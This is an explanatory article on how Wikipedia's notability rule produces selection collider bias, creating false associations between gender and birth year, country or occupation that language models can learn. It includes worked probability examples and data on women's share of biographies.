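# How Wikipedia's notability rule can create false links between gender and birth date, place or occupation in language models

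## Notability, selection and what a language model learns from Wikipedia

Selection collider bias is an association between two variables that appears in a dataset because both affected which cases were included. The association may not exist outside the dataset. Wikipedia, for example, has biographies only of people its editors judge notable, and for much of history women were less likely than men to meet that test, by a margin that differs between periods and countries. Among people with biographies, birth year is therefore correlated with gender, even though a baby born in 1801 was about as likely to be a girl as one born in 2001. A language model trained on Wikipedia can learn this correlation and apply it to people in general.

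The American statistician Joseph Berkson described the statistics behind this effect in 1946. Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, introduced the effect's name in 2022 in work on language models.

### The notability rule

Notability is Wikipedia's test for whether a subject may have its own article. Under the 2024 version of the guideline, editors presume that a topic merits an article once it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Coverage is significant if it treats the topic directly and in enough detail that an editor can write from it without doing original research. A newspaper article about Bill Clinton that mentions a high-school jazz band in passing is not significant coverage of the band. Reliable sources have editorial oversight, and independent sources exclude autobiographies, press releases and the subject's own website.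 Editors generally expect more than one source and want secondary sources, which may be in any language and need not be online. Because notability is only a presumption, editors may still decide against an article after discussion. They flag biographies of living people for deletion every day, according to *You Finally Got a Wikipedia Page. Then It Vanished* (Rowlands, 2026), which recommends a magazine feature about the people affected.

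Notability is narrower than fame. An article in The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes it as related to the everyday notion of noteworthiness but more specialised. It depends on whether suitable sources exist, whatever the current state of the article. A badly written article about a well-documented person therefore meets the rule, and better writing cannot make someone notable if nobody outside Wikipedia has covered them.

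The guideline also describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator", because a topic becomes notable only after the outside world has taken notice of it. This part of the rule matters most for gender. A woman born in 1801 fails the general test, whatever she achieved, if neither her contemporaries nor later historians wrote about her at some length.

Under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)*, people are also likely to be notable if they have won a well-known and significant award, made a widely recognised contribution to the enduring historical record of a field, or have an entry in their country's standard national biographical dictionary. Editors presume that anyone who has held national or state-wide office, or sat in a legislature at either level, is notable. Being the spouse or child of a well-known person is not enough by itself. Several of these criteria depend on whom other institutions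 selected in the past. Women could not sit in the British House of Commons before 1918, so a criterion that covers all members of parliament equally includes only men from the centuries before then.

Wikipedia has a separate notability guideline for academics, *Notability (academics)*, because many scholars are influential without anyone having written about their lives. A scholar who meets any one of its eight conditions does not also have to pass the general test. The conditions include highly cited research, a named chair at a major university, election to a highly selective learned society and the chief editorship of a major journal. Editors sometimes sum them up as the "Average Professor Test", which is whether a researcher clearly stands out from the average in the field. According to the guideline, the main citation databases are incomplete, especially for less developed countries,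 so a scholar's country can affect how easily an editor can show that the work had an impact.

Under Wikipedia's guideline for athletes, *Notability (sports)*, by contrast, a medal or title only suggests that coverage exists, and the article must eventually meet the general test. It must also cite at least one source with significant coverage, and databases of results do not count. The criteria vary by sport and sometimes by sex. In the 2024 version, a male cyclist could meet the criteria in five ways, including by winning a stage of a Grand Tour such as the Tour de France. A female cyclist had only three ways, but one was looser than the male equivalent. She could win any race classified by the sport's international federation, whereas a man had to win a race of a minimum class. Which sex had the easier path is hard to tell from the text alone, but the example shows that the chance of passing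 can depend on gender and occupation together.

Place also affects who passes the notability test. Peoples Gazette's *Why do many Nigerians fail the Wikipedia notability criteria?* (2023) reported that popular Nigerians, including celebrities, often have their articles deleted. This is a newspaper's observation rather than a count, but one would expect it because the test depends on published sources. If a country has few publications that editors accept as reliable, few of its people will pass, however well known they are at home.

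### How selection links unrelated things

In statistics, a collider is a variable caused by two or more other variables. The standard everyday example is celebrity. Suppose that 1,000 people want to become film stars, and that talent and good looks are unrelated among them. 250 have both, 250 have only talent, 250 have only looks and 250 have neither. The film industry rejects the 250 who have neither and makes stars of everyone else. Among the original 1,000, half of the good-looking people are talented, and so are half of the plain ones. Among the 750 stars, half of the good-looking people are talented (250 of 500), but all of the plain ones are. A film fan who sees only stars could easily conclude that beauty goes with a lack of talent.

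The fan is looking at a group whose membership depended on both traits, so within it the absence of one trait is evidence for the other. In Berkson's medical example, a hospital patient who does not have diabetes must have come in for some other reason, possibly an inflamed gallbladder. Gallbladder disease will therefore be more common among the hospital's non-diabetic patients than in the general population, and a doctor working only from hospital records may find a link between the two illnesses that does not exist in that population. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

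Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a particular value. Whether this helps or harms depends on how the variables cause one another. A confounder is a common cause of two things, as hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings, and the remedy is to condition on it by comparing days of similar temperature. A collider is a common effect of two things and should not be conditioned on. Analysts can't avoid doing so when the collider determines which cases get into the dataset, because the rejected cases are not there to compare.

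The strength and direction of the resulting link depend on how the two causes combine to affect selection, and some combinations produce no link.

### The causal graph for biographies

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A missing arrow also has a meaning: it states the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, drew such a graph for Wikipedia biographies. Its central part looks like this:

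birth date or place → access to resources ← gender

access to resources → inclusion in Wikipedia

The causal diagram has no arrow between gender and birth date or place, because being born in a given year or country does not make a person male or female. But all three affect access to resources, meaning whatever a person needs to become known, so access is the collider. McMilin reasoned that this access has generally become less unequal between men and women over time, though not evenly in every place, and that generally only people who have it gain the recognition a Wikipedia entry requires. Inclusion, written S, is 1 for people who have a biography and 0 for everyone else.

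A dataset of biographies contains only people with S=1. Selecting on S conditions on an effect of the collider, access, while access itself remains unobserved. Because inclusion depends on access, this selection still links the two causes of access, as selecting on access directly would. If G stands for gender and W for birth date or place, and the two are independent in the population, then P(G | W) = P(G), where the bar means "given". Knowing when or where someone was born does not change the probability that they are a woman. Among people with biographies it does, so P(G | W, S=1) differs from P(G | S=1).

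The graph is a hypothesis. McMilin wrote that it came from "intuition and domain knowledge", and nobody has recorded "access to resources" for the people in Wikipedia or for those left out. It also combines causes that a historian would want to separate. Women may be missing because universities and parliaments excluded them, because newspapers and historians ignored what they did, or because Wikipedia's editors applied the notability rule to them more strictly. Each of these would produce a link between gender and birth year among biographies. Finding the link therefore does not show how much of it the notability rule created and how much came from the sources the rule relies on.

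The graph describes occupation less well than date and place, because gender and occupation are already associated in the population. McMilin pointed out that many of the associations between gender and occupation in language models reflect real inequality. Selection can still strengthen or weaken these associations, but detecting the distortion requires comparing the biographies with figures for the whole workforce. Date and place make a cleaner test. For birth year, the comparison is easy because the correct share of women is close to half for every year.

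### What a model learns from selected text

Language models learn by predicting words hidden from them. Models in the BERT family, which Google began in 2018, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Models in OpenAI's GPT family predict the next word from the words before it. Both kinds of model assign a probability to every entry in their vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual word a lower probability, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that loss.

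The surrounding words often do not determine a missing word. For example, "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" is equally good English with "he" or "she". McMilin (2024) writes in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that many words may be acceptable, but only one minimises the loss for that piece of training text. A prediction task is underspecified when its input lacks the information needed to decide the answer. Models that predict the next word probably meet such tasks most often near the start of a text, where they have little context.

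If a model is trained on 100 sentences about people born in 1801, identical except that 90 have "he" in the gap and 10 have "she", its best prediction depends on how the loss is calculated. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Giving "he" 0.99 lowers the average to 0.47, despite a high loss on the ten sentences with "she". The lowest possible average, 0.33, comes from giving "he" exactly 0.9. Without other information, the best prediction is therefore the frequency in the training text. If that frequency changes with the year in the sentence, so does the best prediction.

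A model trained on biographies learns P(word | text, S=1), the probability of a word given the surrounding text *and* given that the person got into Wikipedia. Its users usually want P(word | text) for the target population, the people or texts they want predictions about. The two would be equal if biographies were a random sample of that population, but biographies are not chosen at random. Adding more biographies chosen in the same way only gives a more exact estimate of the wrong quantity. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) draws on earlier proofs in causal statistics to argue that, under the assumed causal graph, the learned probabilities will not approach the unbiased ones without further data or assumptions.

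The same paper illustrates the difference with the example of guessing the gender of a random person born in 1801. With no other information, either guess is about equally likely to be right. If the person is known to have a Wikipedia page, "male" becomes the sensible guess, because the recognition needed for a page was much harder for women to obtain at that time. For a person born in 2001, knowing that they have a page should shift the guess less.

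People can keep these questions apart because they know both the world and Wikipedia. For a model trained only on selected text, S equals 1 in every example, so it has no contrast from which to learn that the link between gender and year depends on having a page. In McMilin's terms, a dependence that was conditional for the human reader becomes unconditional for the model. If asked about an ordinary person born in 1801, the model will give the answer that suits a person with a biography. This association is spurious because it holds in the training data but not in the target population.

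The argument applies most strongly to a model trained only on biographies. Real models also train on books and web pages, which are subject to other kinds of selection, and the style of a passage gives some clue to its source. A model could in principle learn one relation between year and gender for encyclopedia prose and another for everything else. Clear evidence of gender in the sentence should also override the year. If the pronoun refers to somebody's daughter, for example, the date should hardly matter. McMilin therefore looked for the effect in sentences that say only that a person was at some stage of life in a particular year or country.

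## When selection creates an association: a worked calculation

Gender and birth date can both affect who gets a biography without being associated among the people who have one. A short probability calculation gives the exact condition for this.

### The product condition

As before, W is birth date or place, G is gender and S=1 marks people with a biography. The inclusion rate s(W,G) is the fraction of people of a given date and gender who have one. By the definition of conditional probability,

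P(W,G | S=1) = P(W,G) × s(W,G) / P(S=1)

If W and G are independent in the population, P(W,G) equals P(W)P(G), so

P(W,G | S=1) = P(W) × P(G) × s(W,G) / P(S=1)

P(S=1) is the same for everybody, so only the inclusion rate can tie date to gender. Suppose that it is a product, s(W,G) = a(W)b(G), with one factor that depends only on date and another that depends only on gender. The right-hand side then splits into P(W)a(W) and P(G)b(G), and W and G remain independent. The converse holds too. If W and G are independent among biographies, rearranging the equation gives

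s(W,G) = P(S=1) × [P(W | S=1) / P(W)] × [P(G | S=1) / P(G)]

which is again a product of a date factor and a gender factor. Independence therefore survives selection if and only if the inclusion rate has this form.

The condition requires women's inclusion rate to be the same fraction of men's in every cohort. That fraction can be very small, but the condition fails if the rate is zero for one group alone, as it was for women in the House of Commons, which was closed to them until 1918. A date factor multiplied by a gender factor can be zero for early women only if it is also zero for early men or for later women.

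The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a case where the product form would arise naturally. Surgery removes a tumour, while an unrelated gene variant raises the risk of a heart attack. Patients survive only if neither the tumour nor a heart attack kills them, and because the two risks act independently, the chances of escaping each one multiply. Surgery and the variant therefore stay unrelated among survivors, although both affect survival. The same would happen on Wikipedia if a fire had destroyed half of all early records, regardless of whom they described, and newspapers had favoured men to the same degree in every period. Women and people from early periods would both be scarce, but the scarcity of women would not vary with date.

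### The odds-ratio formula

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and it equals 1 when there is no association. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of a known result about how selection changes it. For an early and a late birth cohort, the result is

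odds ratio among biographies = odds ratio in the population × [s(late, women) × s(early, men)] / [s(late, men) × s(early, women)]

Selection multiplies the size of each of the four groups by that group's inclusion rate, and P(S=1) cancels in the odds ratio. If gender and date are unrelated in the population, the population odds ratio is 1, so the odds ratio among biographies equals the cross-product ratio of the four inclusion rates.

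Real birth dates span many years rather than two cohorts. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to variables with any number of values. On a logarithmic scale, a product becomes a sum, so a departure from the product condition appears as an extra term that involves both variables. The exponential of that term is the factor by which selection multiplies the odds ratio. Suppose that women's inclusion rate, relative to men's, rises by 1% with each birth year. The odds that a biography describes a woman then also rise by 1% per birth year, which multiplies them by about 2.7 over a century. This holds however the total number of biographies varies with birth year.

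### An invented example with birth dates

In this made-up example, an early and a late cohort each contain 100,000 people, half of them women. Wikipedia has biographies of 40 men and 4 women from the early cohort, and of 60 men and 20 women from the late one. Women are therefore 9.1% of the early entries (4 of 44) and 25% of the late entries (20 of 80). The odds that an entry describes a woman are 4/40 in the early cohort and 20/60 in the late one, so the odds ratio, late to early, is 3.33.

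The inclusion rates per 100,000 people of each sex are 80 for early men, 8 for early women, 120 for late men and 40 for late women. The formula gives the same answer, (40 × 80) / (120 × 8) = 3.33. All of the association comes from selection, because women are half of both cohorts.

If the number of late women is 6 instead of 20 and nothing else changes, women are 6 of 66 late entries, which is again 9.1%. Women's inclusion rate is then one tenth of men's in both cohorts, so the product condition holds and the odds ratio is 1. Wikipedia includes far fewer late-born women in this version than in the original, but its biographies contain no link between gender and birth date, so under-representation alone does not create one.

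A language model trained on either set of biographies would prefer "he" for both cohorts, but only the original set would teach it to change that preference with the date. A strong preference for "he" in a sentence about 1801 is therefore evidence of a link with date only if the preference differs in sentences about other years. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar distinction in epidemiology. Researchers accept that selection makes a study's percentages unrepresentative, but they often assume that it leaves associations between variables largely intact. The paper argues that this assumption is unsafe because selection can also act as a collider.

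The table adds two more invented cases, both with the same early cohort of 40 men and 4 women.

| Late cohort | Late men | Late women | Women's share, early | Women's share, late | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women gain relative to men | 60 | 20 | 9.1% | 25.0% | 3.33 |
| Women stay at a tenth of men's rate | 60 | 6 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Both sexes gain 20 biographies | 60 | 24 | 9.1% | 28.6% | 4.00 |
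| Only men gain biographies | 120 | 4 | 9.1% | 3.2% | 0.33 |

Adding 20 men and 20 women produces the strongest positive link in the table, because 20 extra biographies multiply the women's total by six but the men's by only one and a half. Jiang and Ding prove more generally that if two traits each raise the chance of selection and their effects add, selection lowers the association between the traits. Here the two traits are being a man and being born late, so the late cohort becomes less associated with men and more associated with women.

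In the last row, the link runs the other way, which could happen if a new route to press coverage, such as a professional sports league, opened only to men in the later period. *Causal Inference* explains that two causes become negatively associated among those selected if either is enough for selection, as talent and looks did among the film stars, but positively associated if selection requires both. Jiang and Ding note that Berkson's published hospital figures also produced a positive association, whereas the usual account of his paradox has a negative one.

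An ordinary causal graph looks the same for both mechanisms. McMilin's graph therefore predicts whether women should be more common among early or late biographies only with the added historical claim that access to resources became less unequal over time.

### The same counts from different causes

Because notability depends on published coverage, selection happens in at least two stages. The inclusion rate is the chance of getting enough coverage multiplied by the chance that a person with such coverage gets an article. The ratio of the four inclusion rates is therefore also a product of two factors, one from the sources and one from the editors.

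Suppose that 80 men and 8 women in the early cohort have enough coverage, as do 120 men and 40 women in the late cohort, and that editors write articles about half of each group. This gives the original example, with biographies of 40 men and 4 women in the early cohort and 60 men and 20 women in the late cohort. The odds ratio was already 3.33 among the people with enough coverage, and the editors did not change it.

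Alternatively, suppose the early cohort has 80 men and 20 women with enough coverage, and the late cohort has 120 men and 30 women. Women are a fifth of both groups, so gender isn't linked to birth date among covered people. Suppose editors then write articles about half of the men in each cohort, but only 4 of the 20 early women and 20 of the 30 late women. The final counts are again 40, 4, 60 and 20, but this time the editors' choices created the whole association.

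A researcher cannot distinguish these histories using only counts of finished biographies. They would also need to know who had enough coverage and still did not get an article. Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, makes a similar point about medical studies that choose their participants in several steps, where an analyst has to check each step separately to rule out selection bias.

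### An invented example with occupations

Occupation is already associated with gender before Wikipedia selects anyone. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there are 100,000 engineers, 15% of them women, and 100,000 nurses, 90% of them women. Wikipedia includes 10 of every 1,000 engineers and 1 of every 1,000 nurses, regardless of gender.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
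| All engineers | 15,000 | 85,000 | 15% |
| All nurses | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Both occupations | 105,000 | 95,000 | 52.5% |
| Engineers with biographies | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| Nurses with biographies | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both occupations, with biographies | 240 | 860 | 21.8% |

Women's share of each occupation is the same on Wikipedia as in the population, and so is the odds ratio. The odds that a nurse is a woman are 51 times the odds that an engineer is. Women and men in the same job are also equally likely to have an article. But women's share of the two occupations combined falls from 52.5% in the population to 21.8% on Wikipedia, entirely because engineers are more likely than nurses to have an article.

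Whether a model would learn the correct probabilities from these biographies depends on which word it has to predict. It would learn them from sentences that give the occupation and hide the pronoun, but not from sentences that give the pronoun and hide the occupation. Only 14.3% of the women in the population are engineers, compared with 62.5% of the women with biographies. Kenah shows that when selection depends on one variable alone, it preserves the probabilities of a second variable given the first, but generally not those of the first given the second. From sentences that reveal neither gender nor occupation, the model would also learn the wrong probability of "she", 21.8%.

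Now suppose that Wikipedia includes women engineers at half the rate of men engineers and leaves everything else as before. Then 75 women engineers and 850 men engineers have biographies, so women's share of engineer biographies falls from 15% to 8.1%. The odds ratio between the occupations doubles, from 51 to 102. Most engineers were men to begin with, so selection has exaggerated an existing association between gender and engineering. If Wikipedia had instead included women engineers at twice the men's rate, their share would have risen to 26.1% and the odds ratio would have halved to 25.5.

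If women in both occupations enter at half the men's rate, the product condition holds again. Women are then 8.1% of engineers and 81.8% of nurses with biographies, and the odds ratio is back at 51. Both shares are still too low, however, and the ratio between them has changed. Women's share of nurses is 6 times their share of engineers in the population, but about 10 times among biographies. Gkatzionis and colleagues prove that selection with no interaction between the variables leaves the odds ratio intact, but can still change a ratio of probabilities if the variables are associated in the population. This problem doesn't affect birth date, because women's true share is about the same in every cohort, and under the product condition their share of biographies is too.

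Biographies alone cannot show whether selection has distorted a link that already existed. An odds ratio of 102 among biographies could come from a population odds ratio of 102 that selection left unchanged, or from one of 51 that selection doubled.

When the selection factor is unknown, Jiang and Ding suggest reasoning about its direction. They apply this to a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death. If antibiotic use and infant death each made a family more likely to be in the study, without reinforcing each other, the true ratio would be at least 1.42. A similar argument for Wikipedia would require knowing in which occupations women's inclusion rate is lowest relative to men's. The real figures on biographies can help show this.

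### What makes an association spurious

"Spurious" has several meanings in this literature. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics and most sciences, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. For example, the tide and the amount of light at night are correlated, but changing the tide would not change the light, and the phase of the moon is the better explanation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, similarly describes two variables whose apparent relationship is a coincidence or comes from an outside confounder. Neither description fits biographies well, because the link between gender and birth date there is systematic and comes from a shared effect rather than a shared cause.

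*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead defines a correlation as spurious if it is present when developers build a system but absent when people use it. By this definition, the correlation between tides and moonlight is not spurious for someone predicting how bright tonight will be, because it will still hold tonight. McMilin's usage is close to this one, since she looks for associations that "do not match our real-world distributions of gender", whatever their cause.

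This second sense is the useful one for language models, but it requires naming a target population. In the original birth-date example, a model learns that women are 9.1% of the early cohort and 25% of the late one. If a tool uses this model to draft new Wikipedia biographies under the same rules, those percentages are reasonable estimates and the link between gender and date is not spurious. If another tool uses the same model to help families write about their ancestors, the same percentages are badly wrong, because about half of anyone's ancestors in every period were women.

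Other targets fall in between. A program that restores damaged nineteenth-century newspapers might need to assign a higher probability to men than to women, since newspapers were selective too, though the proportions may differ from Wikipedia's. Mathur and Shpitser (2024) make a similar distinction for medical studies in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, giving one test for bias relative to the general population and another for bias relative to the selected sample.

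A distorted link is only partly spurious. In the occupation example, a model that expects an engineer to be a man is right that most engineers in the whole workforce are men. Its error is to put the share of women at 8.1% instead of 15%, so the size of the gap is more informative than a label such as "spurious". Even 15% would be wrong for a target such as the engineers of one country where women are better represented.

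### Selection bias without a collider

An earlier definition tied selection bias to conditioning on a collider, which is a common effect of two variables. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and two colleagues, traced its examples to this kind of conditioning. Hernán (2017), in *Invited Commentary*, added a case that has no common effect. Selecting on a factor that influences the outcome but is unrelated to the suspected cause can also produce bias. This happens if the suspected cause does affect the outcome and the factor's association with the outcome differs across levels of that cause.

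An invented example with two countries, A and B, shows how this could affect biographies. Each country has 100,000 men and 100,000 women. In country A, 9,000 men and 1,000 women are engineers, so 10% of engineers are women. In country B, 7,000 men and 3,000 women are engineers, so 30% are women. Across both countries, 4,000 of the 20,000 engineers are women, or 20%. Suppose Wikipedia includes 9 of every 1,000 people from country A and 1 of every 1,000 from country B, perhaps because country A has more newspapers that editors accept as sources. Within each country, gender and occupation don't affect inclusion.

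Wikipedia then has 90 engineers from country A, 9 of them women, and 10 from country B, 3 of them women. Women are 12 of the 100 engineers with biographies instead of 20. Inclusion depends only on country, and country is unrelated to gender, so there is no collider, but the link between gender and engineering has still become stronger. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, a paper on genetic epidemiology, gives the intuition that an overall effect is an average over different kinds of people, and that selection changes the mix.

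The odds-ratio formula still works here because it is arithmetic and assumes nothing about causes. For the same reason, its inputs can be misleading about causes. Within each country, men and women engineers are equally likely to have biographies. Across both countries combined, 5.5 of every 1,000 men engineers have biographies but only 3 of every 1,000 women engineers do, which could wrongly suggest that women face a stricter standard.

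The best-known medical example gives only weak support for the principle. Hernán credits it to the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who in 1977 described a study that had lost contact with some of its participants. The risk ratio (one group's risk divided by another's) was 2.05 among those who remained and 1.69 in the full cohort. Kenah re-examined the numbers and found it unclear whether the difference was systematic or due to chance. When he multiplied the size of the cohort by 100, exposure and dropping out no longer appeared to be independent, which would make selection a collider after all. This doubt does not affect the two-country example, because its figures are exact.

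Hernán's point changes little for birth date because it applies only when there is a real association for selection to alter. If gender and birth date are unrelated within every country, choosing more people from some countries than others leaves them unrelated, so a link among biographies means that inclusion depended on both. For occupation, a gap between Wikipedia and the workforce could come from Wikipedia treating women and men differently, covering some countries more than others, or both. Only the different treatment of women and men would make inclusion a collider between gender and occupation.

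## Who has a biography: women's share by birth year, country and occupation

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the English Wikipedia's biographies were about women (435,186 of 2,135,812). This count comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer Wikipedia editors who write articles about women. The share was 15.53% in October 2014 and passed 20% in December 2024. Women made up 28.3% of the net increase in biographies in 2025, and between 27% and just over 30% in each of the five years before that. If this proportion does not change, the overall share will stay below about 30%.

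A language model learns from Wikipedia as it stood when its training data was collected. At the start of 2018, the year BERT appeared, women's share of biographies was 17.4%. Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025), in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time*, sorted biographies by the year editors created them. Women were the subjects of 6.98% of the articles from 2001 and 23.24% of those from 2022. The Wikipedia Gender Dashboard, the public website they built from these data, gives an overall share of 17.13% (126,849 women), lower than the editors' own count. The dashboard is less complete because the researchers found people through DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, which returned about 83% of the entries they wanted. They also dropped 47,838 entries that had no recorded gender.

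Many studies instead use Wikidata, a database of structured facts that serves Wikipedia's editions in all languages. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found that women were 28.71% of the 5.2 million people with a stated gender on 6 August 2026. This share can be higher than the 20% figure because Wikidata also includes people without a Wikipedia article, who never had to pass the notability test. In January 2016, 98.1% of the people on Wikidata had an article in at least one language, according to *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators* (Klein, Gupta and colleagues, 2016). A few years later, *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan and colleagues, 2022) found that about a quarter of its 4.7 million people had no article. Older Wikidata counts therefore better reflect whom Wikipedia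 selects.

### Birth year

Under the product condition, women's share of biographies would be the same for every birth year.

Women's share of biographies varies by birth year, country and occupation. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (Klein and Konieczny, 2015) examined 2,561,999 people who had Wikidata entries in October 2014. Women were 15.6% of those with a recorded gender. Their share was lowest around 1800 and then rose in all nine of the study's cultural regions. This work grew into the Wikidata Human Gender Indicators, a set of weekly counts by gender, birth year, country, occupation and other features. In the counts for 3 January 2016, women were 25.9% of the men and women born in 1981 and 26.9% of those born in 1985, with a slight dip for those born in 1983.

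Laouenan and colleagues found a similar pattern among 2,291,817 people with a biography in at least one of seven European-language editions. Women's share fell to between 5% and 10% around 1750, then rose to between 20% (Africa) and 30% (Asia and Oceania) by the end of the series. A rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 2.25, and a rise from 5% to 30% multiplies them by about 8. *A Brief History of Human Time*, which describes an earlier database of the same kind, puts the low point in the seventeenth century and the highest share, 25%, among the most recent cohorts. The date of the low point is therefore uncertain, but all three databases show a fall followed by a rise.

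Before the low point, the link between gender and birth year was reversed, so biographies of people born later were less likely to be about women. Klein and Konieczny suggest that many women were notable because of their family status, such as royalty and the daughters of famous men. Laouenan and colleagues' list of the ten most famous women who died before the year 500 partly fits this, since it includes Cleopatra and several Roman empresses but also a number of saints. Comparisons between 1801 and 2001 fall in the period when women's share was mostly rising.

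The Signpost attributed the scarcity of women born before 1900 to a lack of sources. Laouenan and colleagues estimate that 15.2% of famous people are forgotten every century, assuming that the same fraction of people became famous in every period. Like the fire in the earlier example, this forgetting would link gender to birth date only if it affected women and men differently.

The recent rise is also uneven. In 2023 Andrew Gray counted the English Wikipedia's biographies of living people by decade of birth, with and without athletes. Gray identified athletes from the infobox, the summary panel at the top of many articles. WikiProject Women in Red reproduces the results. Subtracting the counts without athletes from the full counts gives the figures for athletes alone.

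| Decade of birth | Women's share, all | Women's share, athletes | Women's share, everyone else | Athletes as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 26.0% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 15% |
| 1930s | 18.1% | 9.2% | 21.2% | 26% |
| 1940s | 19.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% | 24% |
| 1950s | 21.1% | 10.8% | 24.7% | 25% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 13.8% | 27.8% | 34% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 15.0% | 33.7% | 46% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 16.0% | 42.7% | 66% |
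| 1990s | 24.5% | 19.7% | 50.5% | 85% |
| 2000s | 25.1% | 22.1% | 54.0% | 91% |

Women's share of biographies has stayed at about 25% among people born since the 1970s, even though it kept rising among both athletes and non-athletes. The overall share stayed flat because athletes, most of them men, grew from 46% to 91% of the biographies. If athletes had made up the same proportion of the 1990s cohort as of the 1940s cohort, women would be about 43% of the 1990s cohort instead of 24.5%.

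Between people born in the 1940s and those born in the 1990s, the odds that a biography describes a woman grew by a factor of 2.6 among athletes and 3.5 among everyone else, but by only 1.35 overall. For a language model, birth year alone is therefore a weak clue to gender over this period. It is a much stronger clue if the sentence also makes clear that the person is not an athlete.

Two features of the table have little to do with how Wikipedia treats women. The high share for the 1920s probably reflects survival, because Gray counted only living people and women tend to live longer than men. Survival may also have raised the shares for the 1930s and 1940s, in which case the later rise is larger than it looks. The 50.5% share for non-athletes born in the 1990s could fall as they age, because few people that young have had time to become senior politicians or professors, while athletes,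 singers and models often become famous young.

Klein and Konieczny fitted an exponential curve to their data and calculated that women's share would reach 50% in February 2034. They expected growth to slow before then. Gray's figures suggest that it already has, though they cover only living people in one language.

To separate the influence of sources from that of editors, Klein and Konieczny assumed that editors' preference for writing about men is equally strong for every period, so any change in women's share over time must come from the historical sources. In the earlier two-stage calculation, this means that the product condition holds for editors and fails for sources. Their only justification for the assumption was that they had no reason to think otherwise. Klein and colleagues listed three possible causes of the increase in women's biographies (women's access to positions of power,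 bias in notability policies and efforts to write about women) and said they could not separate their effects.

### Country

Klein and Konieczny found that women's share of biographies ranged from about 12% to 27% across their nine cultural regions, a statistically significant difference. Among countries, Sweden had the highest share (34.5%), followed by South Korea (34.4%), the Philippines (32.3%) and Bahrain (31.7%). In the January 2016 data, the share was close to 28% each for China, Korea and Japan, 22% for Russia and 19% for the United States. The odds that a biography describes a woman were thus about 1.7 times as high for the three East Asian countries as for the United States.

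Sex ratios in the population are too similar to explain this. Yunus and colleagues give women's average share of the world population between 2000 and 2022 as 49.6%. Typically, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China in the 2000s the figure was close to 120, but that would change the odds by a factor of only 1.14, and it would lower women's share, whereas China has an unusually high share of women among its biographies. Some Gulf states have more extreme ratios. Women are fewer than a third of Qatar's residents because most of its many migrant workers are men. These workers were mostly born elsewhere and are not citizens, so they should hardly affect a count by birthplace or citizenship. A model should therefore favor "he" in a sentence about somebody *living* in Qatar, but treat "he" and "she" as nearly equally likely for somebody *born* there.

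A country with a high share of women among its biographies does not always rank high on gender equality. South Korea and Bahrain were second and fourth by women's share of biographies, but 117th and 124th on the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index. Klein and Konieczny thought that East Asian countries might have high shares because celebrities are more prominent there and include more women. To test this, they searched seven language editions for words such as "actor", "singer" and "model" in the opening lines of biographies of people born between 1930 and 1989. Women were significantly more likely than men to be celebrities, but only the Tagalog edition, from the Philippines, was significantly more focused on celebrities than the baseline. The Japanese, Korean and Chinese editions were also more focused on celebrities, but not significantly, so the explanation is plausible but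 poorly supported.

Klein and colleagues compared their ranking of countries with four established indices of gender inequality. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was highest for the Gender Equity Index (0.457) and lowest for the United Nations' Gender Development Index (0.299). Both indices cover education and income, but the Gender Equity Index also covers women in positions of power, while the UN index covers life expectancy. Klein and colleagues concluded that notability on Wikipedia is more closely related to power than to health.

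That would fit Wikipedia's presumption that every national legislator is notable, but the evidence is indirect. Each index combines several measures, and the researchers chose the range of birth years that produced the highest correlation for each index. The comparison also cannot show whether power matters more than education, because both indices include education.

Women's share of biographies can differ between countries because people become notable in different occupations, so comparing a single occupation is more informative. *SQuIREL* (2026), a study of how complete Wikidata's entries are, compared Nigerian and British writers. Women were 426 of the 1,822 Nigerian writers (23%) and 4,649 of the 12,645 British ones (37%). Some of this gap may exist among all writers in the two countries, not only those in Wikidata.

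Kronk measured how well Wikidata represents various groups by dividing each group's share of entries by its share of the world population. The ratio was 0.57 for women, 0.27 for people from the Global South and 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America. Kronk describes the last figure as a greater disadvantage than either of the other two. A lower ratio would be expected even if gender and place did not interact, since 0.57 × 0.27 is 0.15. The difference between 0.15 and 0.11 could be a sign that they do interact, but the geographical categories do not match well enough to be sure.

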